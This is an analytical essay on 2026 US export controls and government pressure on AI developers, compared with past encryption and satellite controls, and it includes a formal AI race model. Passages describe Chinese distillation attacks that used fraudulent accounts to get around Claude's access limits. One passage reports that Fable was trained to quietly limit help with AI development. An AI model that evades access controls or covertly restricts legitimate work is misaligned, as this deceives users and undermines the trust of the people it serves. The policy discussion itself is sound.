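Following Carney's advice to have more than one option is the cheapest precaution, and customers can do it before any gigafactories are built. A hospital or bank can keep buying the best American model while regularly testing its systems with an open-weight model and keeping enough computing power to run that model. If it lost access to the American model, it would lose some quality but could continue working. AI Frontiers observes that European governments haven't yet built American models deeply into public services, so switching is still fairly easy. It will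 become harder as they connect more of their work to one supplier's agents.

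## What happened when earlier export controls bound American firms?

The US government has twice treated a widely sold commercial technology as a weapon and later backed down. It loosened its controls on strong encryption in 2000, after most of a decade of argument, and its controls on commercial satellites in 2014, after 15 years. Both sets of controls slowed foreign access for a time and sent some customers to foreign suppliers. Companies blamed them for larger losses than the evidence supports.

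### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. In the early 1990s the State Department controlled strong encryption as a munition. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software through the Commerce Department's easier process if its keys were only 40 bits long.

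The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) identifies two purposes behind the controls on encryption exports. Intelligence agencies wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, which they knew they couldn't stop forever. The government also wanted to monitor and influence what companies developed, which it could do because any company that hoped to export had to show officials its product.

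Americans could legally use encryption of any strength, but most companies didn't want to make one version for the United States and a weaker one for export. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration therefore used export rules to steer domestic products towards "key recovery", which lets someone other than the user obtain the key.

The government's best-known attempt to keep access to encrypted communications was the Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted phone calls while the government held a copy of each chip's key. Using it was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government wanted it. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the government's access, and the plan soon collapsed.

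The government also investigated individuals. Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, which spread around the world over the internet after its release in 1991. Prosecutors spent about three years considering whether this was an illegal arms export, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export his academic paper, source code and instructions in English. He sued in February 1995, and a district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech.

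In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, but Bernstein still needed a licence. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. The rules didn't allow a court to review the final decision. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explains that a constitutional claim was almost the only way for an exporter to get before a judge.

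Bernstein won again at the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Two of the three judges held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before publication. They objected that officials had unlimited discretion and faced neither a firm deadline nor court review. They also cited evidence that software companies avoided criticising the export regulators in public for fear of losing licences.

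The court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor to rehear the case with more judges, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the appeals court sent the case back in April 2000 and that Bernstein lost in 2003, when the district judge found that he no longer had standing to sue. Like the customer that sued over Anthropic's models in June 2026, he never got a final ruling on the original restriction.

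### What the encryption controls cost

The most quoted estimate came from a study sponsored by 13 large technology companies, including IBM and AT&T. The study predicted that American firms would lose up to 30% of an expected $200 billion in computer sales in 2000, as *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (1996) reported. The estimate counted whole computer systems, on the theory that a customer who couldn't get strong encryption would buy everything elsewhere.

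A study that year by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets. The NSA had an interest in keeping the controls, but the study also reported that customers sometimes chose foreign products because American ones looked weaker.

Foreign substitutes for American encryption products existed. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 of them from 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption. An industry lobbying group paid for part of the survey, and the count doesn't measure sales.

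Their best example of a lost market is Brokat, a German company that entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had half the European market, though encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. A government advisory committee thought Brokat's success was an early sign that American companies would lose ground in electronic commerce generally. The controls clearly cost some companies sales, but the committee's broader prediction was wrong. Brokat went bankrupt in 2001, and American companies went on to lead the industry.

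The government gained several years in which much of the world's ordinary software used encryption that its agencies could break. How much useful intelligence this produced is secret. The weakness also helped other attackers, and it outlasted the controls. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old "export-grade" keys, so attackers could force supposedly secure connections to use them.

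In January 2000 the U.S. government let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single review. It had come under pressure from industry and from the Bernstein case. One senator told a Senate hearing that members of Congress were also pushing to allow exports of strong encryption wherever foreign products were equally strong. The products permitted for export had also become very weak. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

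### Satellites go back on the munitions list

In 1996, control of commercial satellite exports moved from the State Department, which regulated them as munitions under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), to the Commerce Department. That February, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed. Engineers from Loral and its competitor Hughes helped investigate. The Pentagon concluded that their work had probably helped China find the fault, and knowledge that improves rockets can also improve missiles.

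Congress responded in 1998 by ordering that satellites return to ITAR control in 1999, although the leak had mainly concerned the rocket. It also took away the president's power to move them again. ITAR applied to any foreign satellite containing even one controlled American part, according to Milbank's *ITAR Reform*. This gave European makers a reason to remove all American parts, and in 2002 the French company Alcatel began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite that customers could launch on cheap Chinese rockets.

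The American share of the market fell, but the size of the drop depends on the measure used. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) gives three. Geostationary satellites are large satellites that stay above a fixed point on the equator.

| US share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue, including government satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
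| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| Geostationary ones only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

Other sources give steeper falls. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that the share dropped from 83% to 50%, while Breaking Defense cites a fall from about 70% to under 30% by 2008.

The geostationary figures are probably the fairest test because they exclude the large fleets of small satellites that American companies launched for Iridium and Globalstar in the late 1990s. Those fleets inflated the earlier American share of all launches. Excluding them, the American share fell by 10 percentage points.

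### How much of the decline did the controls cause?

Some lost sales are easy to trace to the rules. The Space Review reports that Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European maker Astrium instead of its usual American supplier, mainly because it feared licensing delays. Telesat Canada also turned to Astrium. The State Department denied fewer than 1% of licence applications from 2003 to 2006, but companies still reported $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales, mostly because approvals took so long.

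The world spent about $40 billion on satellites in those four years, so American makers would have earned about $8.4 billion more if they had kept 63% of the revenue instead of 42%. The reported losses of $2.35 billion are a little over a quarter of this. The true fraction could be higher, because a company may never hear from a customer who rules out American suppliers in advance. It could also be lower, because the $2.35 billion covers all space products and companies had a reason to exaggerate.

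Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that the usual story blames the controls too much. The dot-com crash bankrupted several American satellite operators just after the rules changed. The industry also records revenue when a satellite is launched, typically two or three years after the order, which means much of the fall in 1999–2001 reflected orders placed under the old rules. The first ITAR-free satellite wasn't launched until April 2005.

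Hoffner also points out that the American share had recovered to 69% by 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the industry's revenue figures include government satellites. American makers could have gained share by selling more to their own military, without winning back any foreign customers. Hoffner's argument about timing is harder to rebut.

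According to SpaceNews, the State Department told the maker of the ITAR-free satellites, by then called Thales Alenia Space, that American suppliers had been misclassifying parts since about 2000. Some of the satellites had therefore contained controlled American parts. Thales Alenia had dropped the product line by 2013.

Even so, companies continued to lose sales. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), they estimated their losses at between $988 million and $2 billion from 2009 to 2012. One wrote that it had become "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries. The trade association put lost revenue at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*.

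Lost sales also overstate the cost to the whole economy. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains that workers and money not used for satellites usually go toward producing something else, so the net loss is normally a fraction of the lost exports.

### What the satellite controls achieved

Chinese rockets went from launching two or three foreign-built commercial satellites a year to launching none by 2000, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Electronics Firm Fined $8 Million For Export Violations*. The controls were only partly responsible, because the rockets' failures had also frightened customers. Meanwhile, China developed its own communications satellite and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

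The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) concluded that munitions controls on widely available satellites provided "no noticeable benefit to national security". The departments wanted these satellites to fall under the Commerce Department's more flexible rules, with fewer restrictions on allies. They still wanted some controls, because a country with little experience in space could use the satellites for basic military communications.

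Manufacturers had complained for years, but the change came only after Defense Secretary Robert Gates and President Obama took up export reform. Congress restored the president's authority in early 2013, and most commercial satellites left the munitions list in November 2014. Sales to China remained banned, which Hoffner thinks made the reform politically possible. Foreign buyers stayed wary for longer. De Selding writes in *Has U.S. satellite export reform worked?* that people at space conferences still jumped when someone mentioned ITAR more than three years later.

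### Do these cases apply to AI?

Both sides in the current dispute cite the encryption controls. The Pentagon's Emil Michael has called them a precedent for restraining AI companies, while Michael Aaron Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, treats them as a warning. Cody accepts that governments can control chips but argues that a trained model is just a file that anyone can send abroad in seconds.

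| Technology | Can officials cut off existing foreign users? | Foreign substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Published encryption code | No | Hundreds of products by 1999 |
| Satellites | Not easily, once delivered | Comparable European satellites |
| AI chips | Not easily, once delivered | Huawei, with under 4% of Nvidia's output |
| Hosted AI models | Yes, within hours | Other models, often a few months behind |
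| Open-weight AI models | No | Copies of the same model |

Cody is right about open-weight models, which spread much as PGP did, but wrong about a model like Fable, which never leaves Anthropic's servers. The government couldn't recall PGP, but it got Fable switched off the same evening. Michael's precedent is therefore weaker than the power he already has. It is a better example of the government's other purpose in the 1990s, which was to influence what companies developed.

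Customers can also replace a hosted model much more quickly than a satellite, so a developer singled out by an order may lose customers faster than Loral or Hughes did under ITAR.

Cody's other example is closer to the dispute over Fable. In 2013 a group of 41 countries agreed to control "intrusion software", meaning tools for breaking into computers. The definition also covered tools that security researchers use to test defences, and the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule after the researchers objected. Officials faced the same difficulty with Fable, because finding a flaw helps both those who want to repair it and those who want to exploit it.

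The Bernstein opinion would give an AI developer only limited help, because it was withdrawn and covered only source code. The judges took no position on object code, which model weights more closely resemble because people can't read them. Their complaints about procedure are more relevant, because a company that receives an export-control letter today still can't get ordinary court review.

Satellites are the closer comparison for chips because both are expensive hardware made by a few companies. But in 1999 Europe already had two major satellite makers that could fill orders American companies lost, and they could escape ITAR by replacing some parts. Escaping American rules is much harder for a chipmaker, which would also have to replace design software and factory equipment. So the satellite case doesn't show that denying Nvidia's best chips to China will quickly create an equal competitor.

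The satellite case is a better guide to how friendly countries may react to chip licensing. Buyers in Canada and the Arab world left American satellite suppliers because of delay and uncertainty, even though the State Department approved nearly every application. The licences that Malaysian and Singaporean data centres have needed since November could have the same effect once those data centres have another good supplier.

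AI controls have so far been quicker to correct than satellite controls were. The Commerce Department lifted its order on Fable after 18 days, because the official who imposed it could also remove it. Satellite makers waited 15 years for relief, partly because the president couldn't act without Congress. A law on AI releases could protect developers from arbitrary orders. But if it named particular technologies or fixed a threshold, it could keep a mistake in force long after the models it was written for were obsolete.

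## Does pressure on domestic developers help or hurt a country in the rivalry?

The effect of pressure on domestic developers depends mostly on what officials want from them. Pressure to close a leak or test a dangerous model can strengthen a country, but punishing a company for refusing a contract term achieves little more than switching to another supplier would. So far the measurable damage to American developers is small, because the June shutdown lasted 18 days and Anthropic's revenue kept growing very fast. Greater damage could come later if staff, customers and investors stop trusting the rules, but that is much harder to measure.

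### The case for pressure

One argument for state pressure is that elected officials, rather than companies, should decide how a military uses AI. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a programme's funding, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. This was one of the Pentagon's reasons for rejecting Anthropic's limits. If suppliers could veto lawful uses, American military policy would depend partly on which company had the best model that year. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement from a group of security researchers asking the government to reconsider the June order, accepts part of this argument, agreeing that "nation-states have a right to regulate" their companies.

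This argument justifies choosing another supplier or passing a law, but not punishing the company that refused. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He asked for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and an end to the government's bulk purchases of Americans' data for surveillance. If Congress passed such laws, elected officials, instead of the company, would set many of the limits Anthropic tried to set by contract.

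Officials also argue that a rival can gain a frontier model's abilities by opening an account, stealing the weights or distilling the model's answers. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* lists tools from OpenAI and Anthropic among those reportedly used. A developer earns money from open access and may not know who its customers are. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, applied this reasoning to Fable in a statement reproduced in the newsletter thezvi. If Fable's safeguards failed, he wrote, Anthropic would have "exposed Mythos and its advanced cyber capabilities to people who shouldn't have them".

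The Center for AI Safety, an outside group, found some merit in this. Its *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people could easily bypass the safeguards, Fable might pose a risk large enough to prompt government intervention in any other technology.

The third argument is for acting quickly. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes the cautious approach: "you stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later". Officials who wrongly stop a harmless model can restore it in a few weeks, but they can't undo a break-in at a power company.

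That reasoning works only if stopping the model prevents some harm and causes little. The June order prevented little, because weaker models could find the same flaws. It also weakened security because, as CEPA explains, defenders constantly find flaws, fix them and test the repairs, and the order took away one of their best tools for doing so.

### The case against pressure

Unpredictable orders make an AI company riskier to fund, join or buy from. The R Street Institute argues that the United States can't win by leaving its leading developers "subject to the political whims of the executive branch". It also expects companies to game rules that look arbitrary, or to comply with them selectively. A developer that can't tell what will trigger an order has good reason to focus on pleasing officials, which may do nothing to make its models safer.

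Some people who dislike Anthropic's politics agree. Adam Thierer, a longtime critic of AI regulation, thinks the company "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington". He still called the June order "truly outrageous" and wrote that the country was moving backwards. His objection is more persuasive than one from an ally because he could easily have said that Anthropic deserved it.

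Pressure also favours competitors that comply. If a government takes contracts from a company that refuses its demands and gives them to one that accepts, it is choosing suppliers partly for their obedience. This matters little when several developers have equally good models, but it hurts the country when the company that refuses has the best model or has noticed a real danger that the others are ignoring.

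Pressure on domestic developers also removes a check on the state. Soldiers and analysts can refuse an illegal order, but Amodei warns that an automated drone army might obey it. As software replaces these people, fewer of them can object. A supplier's contract can prevent misuse, whereas courts and Congress usually respond afterwards. The contract is still a poor substitute for law, because nobody elected the supplier and it may drop its principles when it needs money. The case for an American lead rests partly on the claim that democracies will use AI with more restraint than China's government. That claim becomes less convincing to allies if no American supplier can safely insist on restraint.

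### What happened to each part of the business

| Effect on | Evidence from 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Military access | The Pentagon moved most of its AI work off Claude in about three months | Some disruption, more control |
| Security against leaks | One new safeguard on Fable; joint work against distillation | Helps when it targets a known leak |
| Speed of research | Anthropic's foreign staff lost its newest models for two weeks or more | Probably a small loss |
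| Revenue | Anthropic's sales rose about sevenfold in seven months | Losses small beside the growth |
| Talent | The June order covered foreign employees | Harmful, size uncertain |
| Compute supply | SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic in May | Little visible harm |

**Military access.** By mid-June, a little over halfway through the 180 days it had allowed, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to a department post reported by Fortune (2026). This speed weakens one side's warning that losing Claude would be a disaster for the military and the other's that the military had no choice but to accept Anthropic's terms. Hegseth wrote that his department had kicked the company out "forever", but that month the Center for AI Safety relayed a Financial Times report that the Pentagon's National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos for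 cyberattacks.

The new safeguard on Fable brought little security benefit, since attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Work against distillation is more promising, because the government has intelligence about foreign companies and the developers can see suspicious traffic. It also needs little coercion, since the government and the developers both want it to succeed. However, Chinese developers can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct attacks (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

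**Speed of research.** American staff could keep using Mythos 5 during the shutdown, but foreign staff couldn't until 26 June. If a third of Anthropic's researchers were affected and each lost a tenth of their output for 14 days, the company would have lost about half a day of research. Both fractions are illustrative, and the loss would grow if researchers came to depend more on their models. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, said the order was plausibly the first regulation, though an accidental one, of AI systems that help build their successors.

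Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion in July, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. The 18-day shutdown cost much less than the $3.2 billion the company would take in over 18 days at the July rate, because customers could still pay for the older models. Sales might have grown faster without the government's actions, so these figures show only that the pressure didn't stop the growth.

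Investors may worry more about future government orders than about the one already lifted. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated during the shutdown that Anthropic's sale of shares could slip to April 2028 in the worst case. After the government lifted the order, the worst-case date moved up to 2027, and FutureSearch judged that half to three-quarters of the damage to its pessimistic forecasts had disappeared. The remaining damage is a rough estimate of the effect of the precedent set by the order. FutureSearch's central estimate of Anthropic's value stayed near $1.1 trillion.

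Anthropic warned investors in its IPO prospectus that the government's attitudes, as well as its actions, could hurt its business (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also warned of possible "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its safety views (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). These warnings are weak evidence of actual harm, because companies routinely list such risks (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows*, 2026).

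An order that bars foreign engineers from using their employer's best model makes the job less attractive to them. It also affects customers that employ foreigners. A bank with staff from 40 countries, for example, might choose a less capable model to avoid the restriction. Figures on job applications, departures and visas before and after June would show how serious the effect on hiring and retention is.

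Hegseth's February order to military contractors could have cut off Anthropic's computing power, but the large cloud companies kept serving it. In May, SpaceX agreed to supply more computing power, although it is a major military contractor and its subsidiary xAI competes with Anthropic. Judge Lin had suspended Hegseth's order by then, which may have made the deal possible.

### Eighteen days out of a three-month lead

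The controls on Fable lasted 18 days. If the best Chinese model is about three months behind the best American one, customers lost access to Fable for about a fifth of the time they could expect it to stay ahead of every Chinese model.

Whether pressure on domestic developers helps or hurts a country depends heavily on the size of its lead. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told a conference in July that the US lead over China was six to nine months, and that it could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies hadn't distilled American models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

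| Assumed lead | Share lost in 18 days |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% |
| 6–9 months | 7–10% |
| 12–18 months | 3–5% |

The share could also be higher than a fifth. In mid-July, about five weeks after Fable's launch, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, was quickly catching up. If Kimi K3 had fully matched Fable by then, the shutdown would have used up almost half of the lead.

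When Fable came back online, the technical gap was about what it would have been anyway, so these figures don't mean that China moved 18 days closer. A research lead depends on what each country's developers can build. Anthropic's American researchers could keep working with the models while Fable was offline, and its absence didn't make Chinese developers work faster.

The calculation leaves out several other things:

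- **Substitutes:** Customers still had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models, so the United States as a whole lost much less than Anthropic did.
- **Timing:** Fable was three days old, so few customers had built anything important on it. The same order six months into a model's life would do more damage.
- **Distillation:** Nobody could copy Fable while it was offline. One commentator joked that China can't distill the best American models "if leading edge american models no longer exist".
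- **Later delays:** If developers now hold back every new model for official tests, the country could lose far more than 18 days over several years.

The last of these is probably the most important. A 30-day wait for each of four models a year would delay access by a total of 120 days, though the tests might prevent a disaster that would do much more harm than the delay.

### A model of a race

Countries and companies in a race may cut back on safety to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score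 wins.

The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, and a disaster at 0. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable anyone is. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Each extra win is worth *s*, the probability that the AI works, so the team gains 0.01 × *s*. But it also loses 0.01 × ½, because it would have won half the time anyway and those wins are now riskier. Cutting safety benefits a team as long as *s* is above ½, so both teams stop at *s* = ½ and the chance of disaster is 50%.

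For *n* teams, by the same reasoning, *s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, both choose complete safety and the risk falls to zero.

Disaster becomes more likely when all teams can see each other's capability. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. With two teams, this raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because the leader is often only slightly ahead and can't be very cautious without losing its lead.

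### When a state tells its firms to hurry

Armstrong and colleagues didn't include governments in their model, but it's easy to add one that sets its own team's level of safety. Suppose a rival team sees this level and responds in its own interest, and all other assumptions are the same as in the two-team case.

| Domestic team's safety | Domestic team wins | It wins safely | Disaster, whoever wins |
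|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the state demands speed) | 65% | 16% | 69% |
| 0.5 (no interference) | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 (the state requires full safety) | 33% | 33% | 12% |

A state that rushes its team wins the race more often but is less likely to end up with an AI that works. The rival also cuts its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.42 to keep up. If the state instead imposes a strict safety rule, the rival no longer needs to take such large risks to win, so it raises its safety level to about 0.82.

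The rule works only if the rival believes the domestic team will follow it. If the rival expects cheating and keeps its safety at 0.5, the domestic team wins 12.5% of the time and the chance of disaster is 44%. This is a reason to prefer a published law to a confidential letter, since a foreign government can check whether a law exists and whether courts enforce it.

Officials who describe a Chinese success as a catastrophe increase enmity, which makes every team less careful. Merging several domestic developers into one project would reduce the number of teams and therefore the risk, but it would also concentrate power in whoever ran the project.

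These percentages aren't forecasts. The race model assumes that there is a single winner, that everyone suffers equally from a disaster, and that precautions always slow a team down. In practice, a more reliable AI model can also be a better product. The June dispute was about customers misusing a finished AI model, which is a different danger from a race to build the first one. The race model is most useful for showing that winning a race and benefiting from it are different goals, and that pressure can help with one while harming the other.

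### What Anthropic has asked the government to do

Anthropic has supported strong government action against China and, more recently, against dangerous models. In testimony to a Senate committee (Chhabra, 2025), the company called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

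Critics find it inconsistent that Amodei has also warned about the dangers of a race. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that "the two things aren't really opposed", because he worries most about two equally matched countries. *2028* explains that when Chinese developers are close behind, American ones feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate.

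The racing model partly supports Amodei's argument. When all competitors know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so a longer lead allows more caution. But chip controls may also increase enmity. If a policy doubles both the lead and the enmity, the leader is no more careful than before. His argument also depends on American companies using the extra time for safety instead of racing one another.

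Two days before the order on Fable, Amodei proposed a power to block dangerous models. A detailed framework from Anthropic (2026) covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An independent evaluator would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse.

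The framework gives lawmakers several ways to limit the agency in charge. They could let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of a significant catastrophic risk. They might also require it to ask a court to impose any penalty. In an emergency, the agency could get a temporary order, which would lapse unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike.

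Amazon's warning couldn't have triggered an order by itself under these rules, because evaluators can't have a financial interest in the developer and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Officials would have needed an independent finding, and might then have had to explain why GPT-5.5 could stay online.

However, if the agency can't act on its own assessment of the risk under this framework, it may be unable to use secret intelligence that a foreign government is exploiting a model. The agency would also depend on evaluators that developers hire. Anthropic recognises that companies could look for a lenient evaluator, and suggests assigning evaluators at random in important cases.

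Some people thought Anthropic had invited the order. Ball replied that there are many kinds of regulation and that the administration had chosen a very bad one. He is right that supporting a power doesn't mean supporting every use of it. But Anthropic did help persuade officials that such a power was necessary, before any law existed to limit how they used it.

### Customer bans and distillation complaints

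Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In September 2025 it also banned companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. Chhabra testified in December 2025 that no other frontier developer had gone as far. Like the American rule on chips, the ban applies across borders based on ownership, but Anthropic adopted it without a government order.

Determined users can get around access restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

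| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Resellers supplied many of these accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 at once and hid the copying among ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which gave DeepSeek examples for training its own model to reason.

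OpenAI later told a House committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had seen, and by July Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week. In a September advisory, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling models (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). OpenAI then accused Moonshot of wide-scale copying (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). China's government threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back Chinese models.

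These disclosures are good evidence that distillation happens, but they don't show how much it helps. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of a 30-trillion-token training run. That comparison understates their value, because a few well-chosen examples late in training can greatly improve a model. Still, Chhabra's claim that distillation halved the American lead needs more support than a count of exchanges. He also has an interest in the claim being accepted, since it implies that chip controls work better than they appear to.

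*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes the AI researcher Tian Feng, who called the complaints an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common in the industry. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate and uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. Tian's reply doesn't address the company's objection to copying a competitor's model through fake accounts, in breach of the terms of service.

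Distillation also complicates the case for chip controls, which may reduce how much Chinese developers can distill while giving them more reason to do it. Anthropic argues that the controls limit distillation because copying a model still takes chips. But copying takes less computing power than discovering the same abilities independently, so a developer that is short of chips has more reason to copy.

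### Do developers use the rivalry for their own advantage?

Critics accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its dominance, or of using frightening predictions as marketing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Their suspicion has some basis, because chip controls weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors and a law against distillation would protect its products. Anthropic also trained Fable to limit its help with developing frontier AI models. The company said it did this to avoid speeding up AI development too much, but critics suspected it of hindering competitors. At first, users couldn't see when the limit applied, and Anthropic made it visible only after a backlash.

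Other evidence suggests the opposite. Anthropic says its customer bans cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. Its proposed law would apply to its own models and exempt small companies, which makes it poorly suited to keeping new competitors out. Amodei rejects the idea that AI has a marketing problem and writes that people are worried because "its risks are real". In April, the company also withheld an earlier Mythos model from the general public, although it could have sold it widely.

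Anthropic's position on slowing down is more open to criticism. In early June, the company wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier development. But it wouldn't pause alone, because that might let the "least cautious" developers catch up. This is a reasonable response to the incentives in the racing model, but if every developer responds the same way, none of them will pause.

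Other companies draw different conclusions from the rivalry. Nvidia argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while OpenAI has asked for "freedom to innovate" and an export policy that spreads democratic AI. Any of these positions could be right, but each suits the business of the company that holds it, so officials shouldn't rely on a developer's account of what would help the country. They can ask for the supporting data and methods, such as how Anthropic calculated that distillation had halved the American lead.
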